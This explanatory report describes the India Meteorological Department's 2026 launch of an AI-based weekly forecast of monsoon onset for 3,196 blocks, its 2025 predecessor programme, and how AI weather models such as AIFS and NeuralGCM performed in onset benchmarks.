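# India's AI forecasts of monsoon onset: the India Meteorological Department's 2026 launch

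## What is the monsoon's onset, and why is it hard to forecast?

The southwest monsoon is the seasonal wind that blows onto India from the sea between June and September and brings the country most of its rain. Farmers time their main sowing by its arrival, which meteorologists call the onset. On 12 May 2026 the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, launched a weekly AI-based forecast that predicts, up to four weeks ahead, when the monsoon will reach 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. India has about 7,200 blocks, which are administrative units below the district. Previously, the department forecast the onset over Kerala, the state at the southwestern tip of the mainland, and tracked the monsoon's progress from there, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026).

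### From Kerala to Rajasthan

Monsoon winds arise because land and sea heat unevenly. According to the Government of Telangana's glossary of weather terms, the zone of greatest heating moves north and south with the sun over the year, and the winds around the Indian Ocean reverse with it. From June they blow from the southwest, carrying a lot of moisture. The current splits at the Indian peninsula. According to *How IMD Declares the Monsoon Onset over Kerala and Monitors Its Advance*, a 2026 explainer, one branch moves up the west coast towards Gujarat, while another crosses the Bay of Bengal to the northeastern states, then turns west along the Ganges plain.

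The India Meteorological Department (IMD) publishes a normal date for the monsoon's arrival in each part of the country, averaged over 1961 to 2019. Its *New Normal Dates of Onset/Progress and Withdrawal of Southwest Monsoon over India* lists 1 June for Kerala, 4 June for Guwahati in the northeast, 11 June for Mumbai, 15 June for Nagpur in the centre, 27 June for Delhi and 8 July for Jaisalmer in the Rajasthan desert.

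In any given year, the monsoon can arrive well before or after these dates. The research report behind the list, by Pai, Bandgar and colleagues (2020), gives a standard deviation of five to eight days over most of the country and nine to ten days in parts of the north and northwest. If the dates follow a bell curve, the monsoon arrives more than one standard deviation early or late in about one year in three. Forecasters call a prediction based only on the historical record, such as these normal dates, climatology. Most farmers already know some version of it, so a forecast is useful only if it is more accurate.

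The monsoon season supplies nearly three-fourths of India's annual rainfall, and Pai and colleagues put the share at 70–90 per cent for most parts of the country. Kharif crops such as rice and cotton, which farmers sow as the rains begin and harvest in autumn, depend on it. Farmers sow rice and cotton earlier when the monsoon comes early, according to CEEW (2025), a Delhi think tank. A farmer with a well or a canal can choose a sowing date and water the seed, but on rain-fed land the rain has to make the soil wet enough for germination and keep it wet afterwards. Much of India's rain-fed land lies in the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India where rainfall tends to vary together. The states it touches had more than 200 million agricultural workers at the last census, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues,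 2026).

The monsoon lasts more than four months in much of the southern peninsula but only about half as long in the northwest. A northwestern farmer who loses three weeks at the start therefore loses a large part of the growing season.

### Three meanings of onset

The onset that makes the national news is the IMD's declaration over Kerala. It rests on fixed tests, which the India Meteorological Department's *Monsoon* page sets out. The IMD watches 14 rain-gauge stations in Kerala, the Lakshadweep islands and coastal Karnataka. After 10 May, at least 60 per cent of them (nine, if all are reporting) must record 2.5 mm of rain or more on two consecutive days. The amount is small, and a passing thunderstorm could supply it, so the IMD also requires evidence that the large-scale monsoon circulation is in place:

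- Westerly winds must fill the lower atmosphere up to the 600 hPa pressure level, about 4.5 km above the sea, between the equator and 10°N and between 55°E and 80°E.
- Nearer the surface, at 925 hPa, the west-to-east wind must blow at about 15–20 knots (28–37 km/h) between 5°N and 10°N and between 70°E and 80°E.
- Outgoing longwave radiation, the heat that the Earth gives off to space, must fall below 200 watts per square metre over the sea just west of Kerala. Tall rain clouds have cold tops that emit little heat, so a low reading from the satellite means deep cloud.

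When all the criteria are met, the IMD declares the onset on the second of the two rainy days. It last did so on 4 June 2026, three days after the normal date. Its press release, *Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala, today the 4th June, 2026* (2026), cites widespread rain, westerlies up to a height of 4.5 km and low-level winds of 20–25 knots.

From then on, the IMD relies much more on judgement to declare the monsoon's advance. Forecasters draw a line on the map, the Northern Limit of Monsoon, and move it north as rain spreads. They look for a sharp increase in rainfall that lasts a few days, check winds and satellite images of cloud and moisture, and keep the line continuous. The advance usually comes in surges with pauses between them.

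Pai and colleagues tried to turn that judgement into a rule. They divided the country into 374 boxes, each one degree of latitude by one of longitude (roughly 100 km across), and set rainfall thresholds for each box based on the days around its declared onsets between 1961 and 2010. Rain had to pass the thresholds on three consecutive days in the wettest regions, and on two days or one in drier regions. They designed the rule to match the IMD's dates as closely as possible. The two sets of dates typically differed by under six days along the west coast but by more than ten in parts of north India, so even in hindsight the onset date can vary by over a week between two reasonable methods.

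Farmers are more concerned with local onset, the start of the first sustained rains at a particular place that are not soon followed by a long dry spell. In practice, researchers look for a wet spell of several days that is substantial by local standards. Local onset can come before or after the day the IMD's line crosses the district, because the line describes a broad region.

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and Gauhati University analysed daily rainfall from 1940 to 2023 and found that small clusters of places with onset form independently around the country and then merge, rather than onset spreading steadily from Kerala. By their measure, the first large-scale onset occurs over Northeast India around 15 May, nearly three weeks before the monsoon becomes established over the peninsula, as Palicha reported in *Monsoon's first large-scale onset occurs over Northeast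 India*.

### Why the Kerala date is a poor guide

The date of onset over Kerala ranged from 29 May to 8 June between 2018 and 2024, according to IMD data in Telangana Today. Farmers elsewhere cannot reliably work out when the monsoon will reach them from the Kerala date, because the rest of the advance does not follow a fixed timetable. Its pace depends on the strength of the winds that cross the equator, low-pressure systems that form over the Bay of Bengal, and slower disturbances of the tropical atmosphere, all of which can change after the onset over Kerala.

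The clearest recent case is 2025, when the monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and then stopped. Masiwal and colleagues date the dry spell that followed over central India from 28 May to 17 June. The monsoon normally reaches Nagpur 14 days after Kerala, so a nearby farmer who counted forward from the Kerala onset would have expected rain on 7 June, in the middle of the dry spell. The IMD did not announce until 13 June that conditions had become favourable for a further advance, The Tribune reported.

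Neighbouring regions can also have different onset dates. In Telangana, in south-central India, rain comes from both branches of the monsoon interacting. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, which has forecast the onset there, found that the monsoon reaches Telangana and an adjoining region on the same date in some years and six to ten days apart in others. Showers before the monsoon are common in Telangana, which makes the true onset harder to recognise.

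A false onset is an early wet spell followed by a dry spell long enough to kill seedlings before the monsoon rains arrive. If the early rain is heavy enough to tempt farmers to sow, they lose their seed and labour, and have to find the money to sow again in what remains of the season. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because a late crop has less time to grow. The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Masiwal and colleagues note that planting much too early can mean losing the whole crop, and that a farmer without savings may reasonably want a very high probability of onset before sowing.

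### Forecasting a season's start

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it predicts. A lead time of a day or two is enough for deciding whether to spray a field, but farmers need a forecast of onset weeks ahead to choose a crop, buy seed and arrange labour.

The established method is numerical weather prediction. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, starts from the latest measurements of wind, pressure, temperature and moisture, and solves the physical equations of the atmosphere in short time steps, which takes a great deal of computing power. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather data how the atmosphere changes. Developers typically train it to predict the state of the atmosphere about six hours ahead, and forecasters extend the forecast by feeding each result back in as the next starting point. Some models are hybrids. Google's NeuralGCM,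 for example, solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes, such as those inside clouds. Once trained, most AI models need far less computing power than conventional ones.

With either method, forecasters seldom rely on a single run, because measurements never describe the atmosphere exactly. Instead they make an ensemble, which is many runs that differ slightly. If the rains begin in a given week in 20 runs out of 50, the raw forecast gives that week a 40 per cent chance.

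Two other government bodies do much of this work alongside the IMD. The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology (IITM), a research institute in Pune, develops forecasting models. It adapted an American model of the atmosphere and ocean to the Indian monsoon, and the IMD now uses that model for seasonal forecasts. The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), in Noida near Delhi, specialises in numerical prediction for the days ahead.

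Forecasters cannot tell a farmer in Nagpur whether it will rain on a particular day three weeks away. Small errors in the starting measurements grow with each step of the calculation until the forecast is no longer useful. The India Meteorological Department's *Frequently asked Questions (FAQs) on Monsoon* reports that forecasts of the distribution of rain are good three to four days ahead and become less accurate beyond five. The low-pressure systems that bring much of central India's rain last about a week or less, so the one that will bring rain to Nagpur in three weeks has not formed yet.

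Masiwal and colleagues describe the monsoon's onset as a continent-wide transition from a dry regime to a wet one. Such large, slow changes show signs earlier than storms do. One slow influence on the onset is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a vast area of cloud and rain that moves east over the Indian and Pacific Oceans in a cycle of 30 to 60 days. Its current position gives forecasters some indication of whether conditions will favour rain over India in two or three weeks. Sea temperatures also change slowly. Forecasting onset also requires less precision than forecasting daily rain. If a wet spell begins on Saturday instead of Thursday, the daily forecasts may be wrong even though the forecast for the week is right. Averaging rain over several days and a wide area removes many errors of this sort.

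The India Meteorological Department (IMD) says the monsoon is hardest to forecast about ten to thirty days ahead. At that range, the starting state of the atmosphere has lost most of its influence on the weather, and the ocean has not had time to change enough to affect it much. Forecasts remain skillful further ahead for larger areas. The IMD finds significant skill up to about three weeks ahead for rainfall averaged over all of India, and up to two or three weeks for central India. For a single meteorological subdivision, useful skill ends at about two weeks. India has 36 subdivisions, with an average of about 200 blocks in each.

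### What the IMD issued before 2026

The department was already publishing forecasts at nearly every time scale. Each May it used a statistical model to forecast the date of onset over Kerala. Once the monsoon had arrived, it published bulletins and maps showing how far the rains had advanced and where they would probably go next, usually over the following few days. For example, on 13 June 2025 the IMD expected the monsoon to reach "some more parts" of Chhattisgarh and Odisha within two days, and parts of Gujarat, West Bengal, Jharkhand and Bihar in the three days after that. The bulletin didn't specify which parts, so a farmer in Chhattisgarh, a state larger than Greece, had to guess whether the forecast covered their area.

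The IMD also issued an extended-range forecast every Thursday. It still publishes these forecasts on its website, including one for the two weeks from 18 June to 1 July 2026 (India Meteorological Department, 2026). They help forecasters anticipate wet and dry phases of the monsoon over broad regions, and agricultural scientists used them to prepare a weekly advisory. The IMD and the state agricultural universities also prepared district advisories for farmers, based on forecasts of rain, temperature, humidity, wind and cloud for the coming days.

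Seasonal forecasts, issued in April and again in May, looked furthest ahead, but they predicted total rainfall rather than the onset date. The India Meteorological Department's *Updated Long Range Forecast for the Southwest Monsoon Seasonal Rainfall during June–September* (2026), for example, put the season's rain over the whole country at 90 per cent of the long-term average, give or take 4 points. That total is useful to a grain trader or a reservoir manager, but a farmer can't use it to choose a sowing date, because the monsoon can start early in a dry year or late in a wet one.

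So a farmer in Madhya Pradesh at the end of May could learn when the monsoon might reach Kerala, more than a thousand kilometres away, and how much rain the country might get by September. But the IMD did not forecast how likely the rains were to begin nearby in the second or third week of June. M. Ravichandran, the senior civil servant at the earth sciences ministry, conceded to reporters at the launch that the department "never said quantitatively" that the monsoon would reach a given district or block by a given date.

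A researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had issued onset forecasts for 22 Indian regions, and in 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of local onset to about 38 million farmers. Yet many farmers had no regular access to official forecasts. In a study in Telangana, J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, found that fewer than 10 per cent received information from the government or agricultural extension services. Most relied on other farmers for weather news, and some expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others.

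## What did the IMD launch in May 2026, and was it India's first?

The forecast the IMD launched on 12 May 2026 fills part of the gap between the Kerala date and the seasonal total. Every Wednesday, the department estimates how likely the monsoon is to reach each covered block over the following four weeks, according to The Week's *Union minister Jitendra Singh launches AI-enabled systems for hyper-local weather forecasts* (2026). "We would be virtually charting out the itinerary of the monsoon," Singh, the earth sciences minister, said at the press conference, which Informist covered.

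The forecast gives probabilities rather than fixed dates. Singh put its error at around four days, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). Mrutyunjay Mohapatra, the IMD's director general, made a bolder claim. He told reporters that on the day the IMD declares the onset over Kerala, people would also learn when the monsoon would reach Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Punjab, Haryana or Delhi. In a normal year, the forecast's four-week range is just long enough for Delhi, where the monsoon usually arrives 26 days after it reaches Kerala. It is too short for Jaisalmer, in the far west of Rajasthan, where the normal date is 37 days after Kerala's. A farmer there would have to wait more than a week after the Kerala announcement for a forecast that covers that date.

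On the same day, the IMD launched a pilot forecast of hourly rainfall in Uttar Pradesh, on a one-kilometre grid and up to ten days ahead. The NCMRWF developed the forecast. The IMD began with Uttar Pradesh because the state has a dense network of rain gauges and weather stations.

The IMD's main product, which it calls a forecast of monsoon advance, predicts something closer to local onset. Ravichandran, of the earth sciences ministry, said the system looks for a continuous five-day spell of rain with no prolonged dry spell in the next 30 days. Forecasters do not apply that test when they move the Northern Limit of Monsoon, so after an early burst of rain, the line might already have crossed a district where the block forecast still shows the monsoon as likely to arrive in two weeks.

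### Who built it and which states it covers

The IMD developed the system with the IITM and the NCMRWF, as Sharma reported in *Now, get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD* (2026). All three belong to the Ministry of Earth Sciences. The IITM built the framework that blends the forecasts, according to *What has the IMD announced ahead of this year’s monsoon?*, a summary by the exam-preparation site SuperKalam of an explainer in the national newspaper The Hindu.

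The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare requested the forecast to help farmers time their sowing, according to SuperKalam's *IMD unveils ‘block-level’ monsoon forecast model* (2026), a digest of The Hindu's news report. It also advised on the design. The earth sciences ministry produces the forecast, and the agriculture ministry distributes it to farmers through its own digital platforms. A year earlier, the agriculture ministry had gone outside the government for its onset forecast.

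Informist's report from the launch lists the 15 states by how much of each the forecast covers:

- **All of the state:** Punjab, Haryana, Uttarakhand, Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh.
- **Most of the state:** Himachal Pradesh, Gujarat, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Jharkhand, West Bengal and Odisha.
- **Parts of the state:** Bihar, Maharashtra and Telangana.

The union territory, a region that the central government administers more directly than a state, is probably Delhi, since Mohapatra named it among the places that would get monsoon onset dates.

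The covered area contains about 44 per cent of India's blocks. Several reports call it the core monsoon zone or rain-fed country, which is only roughly true, because Punjab, Haryana, Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand lie north of the central belt, and wells and canals water nearly all of Punjab's cropland. Farmers in Punjab can still use an onset forecast to plan pumping, for example, but they have less to lose from a false onset than farmers in rain-fed parts of Madhya Pradesh.

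The forecast also leaves out some heavily rain-fed land. It omits about 4,000 blocks, including all of those in Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Kerala and the northeastern states. One reason is that forecasting for every block in India would require a denser observing network than many states have, according to the SuperKalam digest. The IMD may also have chosen the states partly on the results of its own tests. The Goan news site Goemkarponn reported that the first phase covers an area where the department had found "encouraging results". If so, the forecast's accuracy there is a poor guide to how well the same method would work in Karnataka or Assam.

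### Conflicting reports

Reports of the launch disagree on several basic facts, mostly for simple reasons.

The IMD almost certainly launched the forecast on Tuesday 12 May. Informist's report, published at 17:26 on 12 May, and the news agency copy in The Week, dated the same day, both say the launch happened that day. Rediff says it happened on Monday, which was 11 May, but its article appeared a day after the other two.

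Some reports give the number of states as 16, and others give 15 states and one union territory. The total is the same because the first figure includes the union territory. Goemkarponn uses both versions in one article.

Reports differ on how many places the forecasts cover. Informist, Rediff and both digests of The Hindu give 3,196 blocks, while Goemkarponn gives nearly 3,067 sub-districts and Sharma more than 3,000. Both counts could be correct for the same area, because blocks and sub-districts often have different boundaries. In most states, a block is used for running development programmes, and a sub-district (a *tehsil* or *taluk*) for land records and revenue. For blocks, 3,196 is the better-supported number.

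Goemkarponn also writes of updates at "district and sub district level". At the launch, the IMD promised forecasts for blocks, which are subdivisions of districts. India has nearly 800 districts, with about nine blocks in each on average. The difference matters to a farmer because some blocks can stay dry after the monsoon has officially reached their district.

The one-kilometre resolution applies only to the rainfall pilot in Uttar Pradesh. The summary above Sharma's article wrongly applies it to the forecast for all 16 states, which is issued by block. A block covers about 450 square kilometres on average, so the summary makes the IMD's forecast sound several hundred times finer than it is.

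The Week reports that the IMD launched both products as pilots. Goemkarponn reports that the monsoon forecast had completed two successful trial runs and would be used operationally for the season, but it gives no dates or scores for the trials. Both accounts could be correct if the IMD issues the forecast every week but still considers it experimental. In that case, the method and coverage could change from year to year.

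### Earlier forecasts

The record of the previous two years contradicts Rediff, which called the system the country's first AI-enabled model for forecasting the monsoon's advance, and Sharma's article, which used the phrase "first ever".

The IMD had used AI before the May launch. In March 2026, the Ministry of Earth Sciences (2026) told parliament that the department had developed meteoGAN, which uses machine learning to provide local rainfall information at a resolution of 300 metres. MeteoGAN does not forecast onset, so it contradicts only the broadest claim, that the launch was the IMD's first use of AI for rainfall.

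Farmers in five of the states on the IMD's list already had a source of onset forecasts two years before the launch, whatever model produced them. In 2024, a pilot sent forecasts of onset and total rainfall to 9.45 million farmers in Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan, Telangana and Chhattisgarh, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. PxD, short for Precision Development, is a non-profit that provides farming advice by phone. It worked on the project with the agriculture ministry and Development Innovation Lab India, the Indian arm of a University of Chicago research group.

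The closest precedent is the agriculture ministry's 2025 programme, which used AI to forecast local onset up to four weeks ahead and reached far more people than the pilot. In September 2025 the ministry called it the "first-of-its-kind targeted dissemination of AI weather forecasts" (Lokmat Times, 2025). That claim is narrower than those made for the IMD's system, and easier to defend, because it concerns sending AI forecasts to a particular group of people rather than making them.

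### The agriculture ministry's 2025 programme

The agriculture ministry ran the programme, and the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a team at the University of Chicago, made the forecasts. The team recruited researchers from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and the University of California, Berkeley, to help it compare weather models. PxD led the design and testing of the messages. AIM for Scale, an agricultural initiative backed by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates, paid part of the cost, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth.

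A university group could supply a forecast on this scale because it used openly licensed AI weather models, which can run on desktop computers, according to Mayank Gupta, one of the researchers. The team chose Google's NeuralGCM and the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and blended their output with about 125 years of rainfall records from the IMD's gauges.

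The IMD was therefore involved in 2025, although it didn't issue the forecast. The researchers used its gauge records in the blend and to judge which models worked. They also counted a local onset only if it came after the IMD had declared the monsoon's onset over Kerala, because their fieldwork had shown that farmers plan around the declared date. Sivananda Pai, who heads the department's agricultural advisory division, publicly praised the approach.

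According to the team's public log, *Forecast Issued* (2025), the researchers ran the AI models every day and met on Tuesdays and Thursdays to compare the blended forecast with the latest rainfall, the current weather pattern and the output of conventional models. They turned the forecast into text messages on Tuesdays and sent an update after the Thursday meeting only if the forecast had changed significantly. A statistical model calculated the probabilities, but people checked the forecast before it reached farmers.

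Each forecast gave five probabilities, one for onset in each of the next four weeks and one for a later onset. To fit the forecast into a text message, the team normally named only the two consecutive weeks with the highest combined probability, or a single week if its probability was above 65 per cent. For example, if the four weeks had probabilities of 10, 30, 35 and 15 per cent, with 10 per cent for later, the message would have named the second and third weeks, which together had a 65 per cent chance.

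The ministry sent the messages in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bangla and Punjabi through mKisan, its text-message service for farmers. The official total is 3.88 crore (38.8 million) farmers in 13 states, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's information service. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) give it as 38 million in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. The state government of Odisha sent recorded voice messages to nearly a million more people. These totals count everyone the authorities sent a forecast to, including some who will not have read or heard it.

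The forecasts were coarse. The team divided India into boxes of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, about 200 km on each side, and every farmer in a box received the same forecast. In central India, a box covers about 46,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Kerala, and contains about 100 blocks of average size. The forecasts were more local than a single onset date for Kerala, but they could not distinguish between districts in the same box, let alone blocks.

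### What became of the 2025 programme

The government decided to keep the service and bring it in house. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026) reported that Bhagirath Choudhary, a junior agriculture minister, set out the plan in a written reply to the lower house of parliament in March 2026. The ministry had surveyed farmers by phone and, encouraged by their response, intended to build the capability into a national forecasting system with the IITM, the IMD and the Indian Space Research Organisation. It planned to add the IITM's physics-based models to the AI framework in time for the 2026 sowing season.

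The system the IMD launched two months later closely matches that description. The agriculture ministry had requested it, and had also commissioned the 2025 forecasts. Both the new system and the 2025 forecasts give weekly probabilities of local onset for up to four weeks ahead. The main visible change from the March plan is in the partners. Sharma names the NCMRWF as a developer alongside the IMD and the IITM, and does not mention the space agency.

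Events in Telangana also suggest that the IMD's system has replaced the earlier one. On 30 May 2026 the state government began sending monsoon forecasts from the IMD's system by WhatsApp, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. Evidence Action, a non-profit that helps to expand anti-poverty programmes, supports the work. Development Innovation Lab India, which helped the ministry to provide the earlier forecasts in 2025, is now the research and evaluation partner.

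It is less clear how much of the 2025 model the new one retains. According to the digest of The Hindu's explainer, the IMD's system blends two forecasting models and draws on nearly a century of weather records. That description also roughly fits the Chicago team's blend of NeuralGCM, AIFS and gauge data. But Choudhary had promised to add the IITM's own models, and Sharma reports that the IMD combines AI models with extended-range prediction systems and statistical techniques. The two models could be the ones used in 2025, Indian replacements or one of each. The 2025 system's accuracy scores therefore may not apply to the IMD's system, even if it is the successor.

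### What was new in 2026

| | Agriculture ministry's programme, 2025 | IMD's system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made by | University of Chicago team with partner universities | IMD, IITM and NCMRWF |
| Area of each forecast | Box about 200 km across | Block |
| Coverage | 13 states | 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory |
| Issued | Tuesdays, with an update after Thursday's review if needed | Wednesdays |
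| Longest lead time | Four weeks | Four weeks |

The clearest difference is that the IMD now issues the forecast. In 2025 India's onset forecast depended on a research team based largely abroad and, in part, on donors' money. The IMD is a permanent public service with its own forecasters, and it already issues the Kerala declaration that farmers follow. If it adopts the block forecast as a regular product, the forecast will no longer depend on a research project continuing. The department also becomes answerable for the results, which it was not when the forecasts came from Chicago.

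The smaller forecast area looks like the most striking change. In an area where the 2025 system gave one set of probabilities, the IMD gives about 100, one for each block. This adds information only if the models or the rainfall records show differences between the blocks. Still, officials in India organise much of their work with farmers by block, so block-level forecasts are easier for them to use.

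The IMD's list has two more states and one more union territory than the ministry's 2025 list, a modest gain in coverage. The new states are probably Gujarat and Telangana, because their main languages, Gujarati and Telugu, were not among the five the ministry used for its messages. The other 13 states on the IMD's list all use at least one of those five languages widely. Coverage within states is often incomplete. For example, when the WhatsApp service in Telangana began, it was available to 1.5 million farmers in 17 of the state's 33 districts, according to Siasat's News Desk in *AI-based system to deliver weather alerts to Telangana farmers via WhatsApp* (2026).

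At the launch, the IMD said it would gradually extend the forecast to more of the country. In its account of the Telangana service, Evidence Action still put the coverage at 16 states and more than 3,000 sub-districts, the same as on 12 May.

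## How well do AI weather models predict when the rains begin?

AI weather models predict the start of the rains in central India better than the historical average date does, up to about two weeks ahead. Most do no better three or four weeks ahead. These are the main findings of a standardised comparison by Masiwal and colleagues, who tested six AI models and one physics-based model on past monsoons. The results helped the University of Chicago team choose the models for the agriculture ministry's 2025 programme. They are only a rough guide to the IMD's 2026 system, which may use other models.

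### How an AI model forecasts

Developers need a complete record of past global weather to train an AI weather model. Measurements leave large gaps, so developers use a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by fitting a physics-based model to the available measurements. Most use ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and start with its data from 1979, when the satellite era began.

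ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, represents the atmosphere at each moment with data that includes wind, temperature and humidity at 13 heights, along with surface conditions such as air pressure and soil moisture. During training, a computer compares each six-hour forecast with ERA5 and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The version that ECMWF put into service in 2025 went through 260,000 rounds of this, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025).

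The trained model works from two successive states:

state in 6 hours = N(state now, state 6 hours ago)

Here N is the trained neural network. A 30-day forecast takes 120 steps. Each result becomes the next "state now", so after the first two steps the model's input is entirely its own output.

Each step adds a small error to the forecast, and the next step starts from that forecast as if it were real weather. To limit these errors, developers also train the model on short sequences of its own predictions. For AIFS, these sequences lasted up to 72 hours. ECMWF did not train AIFS to forecast mid-June from late May, or give it a definition of monsoon onset. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS-SUBS* that training on much longer sequences takes a lot of computing and is numerically unstable. They add that the predictable part of the weather three to six weeks ahead is weak,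 so a model trained on short forecasts has difficulty learning it.

The way developers score errors in training also affects rainfall forecasts. If a band of heavy rain is equally likely to cross Nagpur or a district 200 km to the north, a model that puts it in the wrong place is penalised twice, for missing the rain that fell and for forecasting rain that did not. Forecasting light rain over both places gives a lower average error. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that models trained to minimise such errors therefore produce smoother weather than the real atmosphere. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS forecasts light rain slightly too often and falls of more than 10 mm too rarely. A model with this fault can miss an onset, because the rain it forecasts may never be heavy enough to count as one.

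AI weather models still depend on physics-based ones. They learn from reanalyses that physics-based models helped to produce, and most start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere made partly with such a model. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorated, the data behind the AI models would too.

### AIFS and NeuralGCM

The two models in the agriculture ministry's 2025 programme work quite differently.

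| | AIFS, version 1.0 | NeuralGCM, rainfall version |
|---|---|---|
| What computes each step | A neural network | Physical equations for the large-scale flow, a neural network for smaller processes |
| Grid spacing | About 28 km | About 300 km |
| Training years | 1979–2022 | 2001–2018 |
| Source of rainfall data | ERA5 | Satellite estimates |
| Sea surface temperature | Not used | Average for the time of year |
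| Result | A single forecast | An ensemble (51 runs in the benchmark) |

AIFS contains no equations of motion, so it can produce physically impossible weather. Early versions sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns any negative value into zero, and trained the model with it in place. This also improved the forecasts of real rain, probably because the model no longer had to learn to predict exactly zero on dry days. AIFS takes about two and a half minutes to produce a ten-day forecast on a single graphics processor.

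ECMWF replaced version 1.0 in August 2025 to correct a problem with its rainfall forecasts. The benchmark used version 1.0, and the forecasts for the 2025 onset came before the correction. It is unclear how much the problem affected rainfall forecasts for India.

NeuralGCM's neural network works on each column of air separately, estimating the effects of processes that the model's physical equations leave out. A smaller network predicts the rain falling from the column, and the model sets evaporation so that the water budget balances. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) gradually lengthened the training forecasts from six hours to five days. They also gave the model random inputs that differ from run to run, so repeated runs produce an ensemble of forecasts.

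NeuralGCM's grid boxes are larger than the 200-km boxes for which the 2025 programme issued forecasts, so any finer detail had to come from other sources, such as AIFS or the rain-gauge records.

The models were also trained on different rainfall data. ERA5's rainfall comes from a physics-based model, and around June it is too low over northwestern India and too high over the southeast compared with the IMD's gauges. The satellite record used to train NeuralGCM has a similar pattern of errors, but Masiwal and colleagues found them smaller, including in the core monsoon zone.

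Yuval and colleagues tested NeuralGCM's rainfall forecasts for 2020, a year they had left out of training. Worldwide, the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all 15 days of the forecast, with both averaged to NeuralGCM's coarse grid. It was less good at predicting very heavy rain, and more than seven days ahead, its probabilities for the wettest 5 per cent of days were less accurate than climatology.

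Neither model had direct information about unusual sea temperatures, although these are one of the slow influences that could help predict onset weeks ahead. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* that AIFS learns something of the sea's usual influence from the air above it. NeuralGCM needs sea temperature and sea ice as inputs but cannot predict them. Masiwal and colleagues could not get the required data in real time, so they gave NeuralGCM the average for each day of the year, which was the same even if the Indian Ocean was unusually warm.

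### What the benchmark measured

Besides AIFS and NeuralGCM, the benchmark covered Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, and the related models FuXi and FuXi-S2S. The physics-based model was ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which includes a simulated ocean. Masiwal and colleagues started hindcasts twice a week from early May until the rains arrived, much as a live service would. Some earlier tests had started shortly before a known event, which makes it hard to measure a model's false alarm rate.

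The models were scored in grid cells of four degrees of latitude by four of longitude, about 400 km across. Ten of these cells cover the core monsoon zone, and each could hold about 400 average-sized blocks. The true onset dates were based on the IMD's daily rain gauge records, which come from a fixed network of 1,380 stations.

Onset was the first day with at least 1 mm of rain in a five-day wet spell whose total reached the local average for such spells. It also had to come after 2 June, the median date of onset over Kerala. The agronomic definition this one was adapted from instead rules out any spell followed within 30 days by ten days with less than 5 mm of rain in total. To apply that test five days before an onset, a model would have to forecast rain 35 days ahead.

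The 2 June rule removes about 74 per cent of false onsets, but it also makes the benchmark miss any genuine onset in May. The IMD's 2026 system does apply a 30-day dry-spell test, so the onset it forecasts is harder to predict than the benchmark's.

Masiwal and colleagues compared each model with climatology, in this case the average onset date in each cell from 1901 to 2024. They used three main measures:

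- **Mean error:** the average number of days between the forecast date and the actual one.
- **False alarm rate:** how often a model forecast an onset that did not come, or that came on a clearly different date. They allowed three days either way for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and five days for those 16 to 30 days ahead.
- **Miss rate:** the share of actual onsets for which the model showed no onset at all in the forecast period.

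For an ensemble, at least half the runs had to show an onset before it counted as a forecast.

### Better than the calendar for two weeks

In the main test period, 2019 to 2024, nearly all the models beat climatology when forecasting 1–15 days ahead. Most had a mean error about two days smaller than climatology's in the core monsoon zone, and most missed fewer onsets. But their false alarm rates were about the same as climatology's, which is less reassuring for a farmer deciding whether to sow after an early shower.

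For forecasts 16–30 days ahead, most models were about as accurate as climatology or worse. The exceptions were the IFS and GenCast, which beat climatology on all three measures up to about three weeks ahead. No model was consistently best across regions and measures, which is a reason to combine several.

The models did better at forecasting the monsoon winds. Masiwal and colleagues also dated the onset by the difference between winds high in the atmosphere and those about 1.5 km up, averaged over a large area around India. By this measure, most models beat climatology by three to four days at lead times of 1–15 days, and most still beat it at 16–30 days. Winds over a large area are probably easier to predict than local rain. The test also favoured the AI models somewhat, because most of them were trained on ERA5 winds and their forecasts were scored against ERA5.

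Ensembles let researchers test probabilities as well as dates. Masiwal and colleagues divided the forecast into five-day periods and used the share of runs with an onset in each period as the probability of onset then. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the onset came in that period and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the rains arrive and 0.49 if they don't, so lower is better. The Brier skill score is the percentage improvement in the Brier score over climatology.

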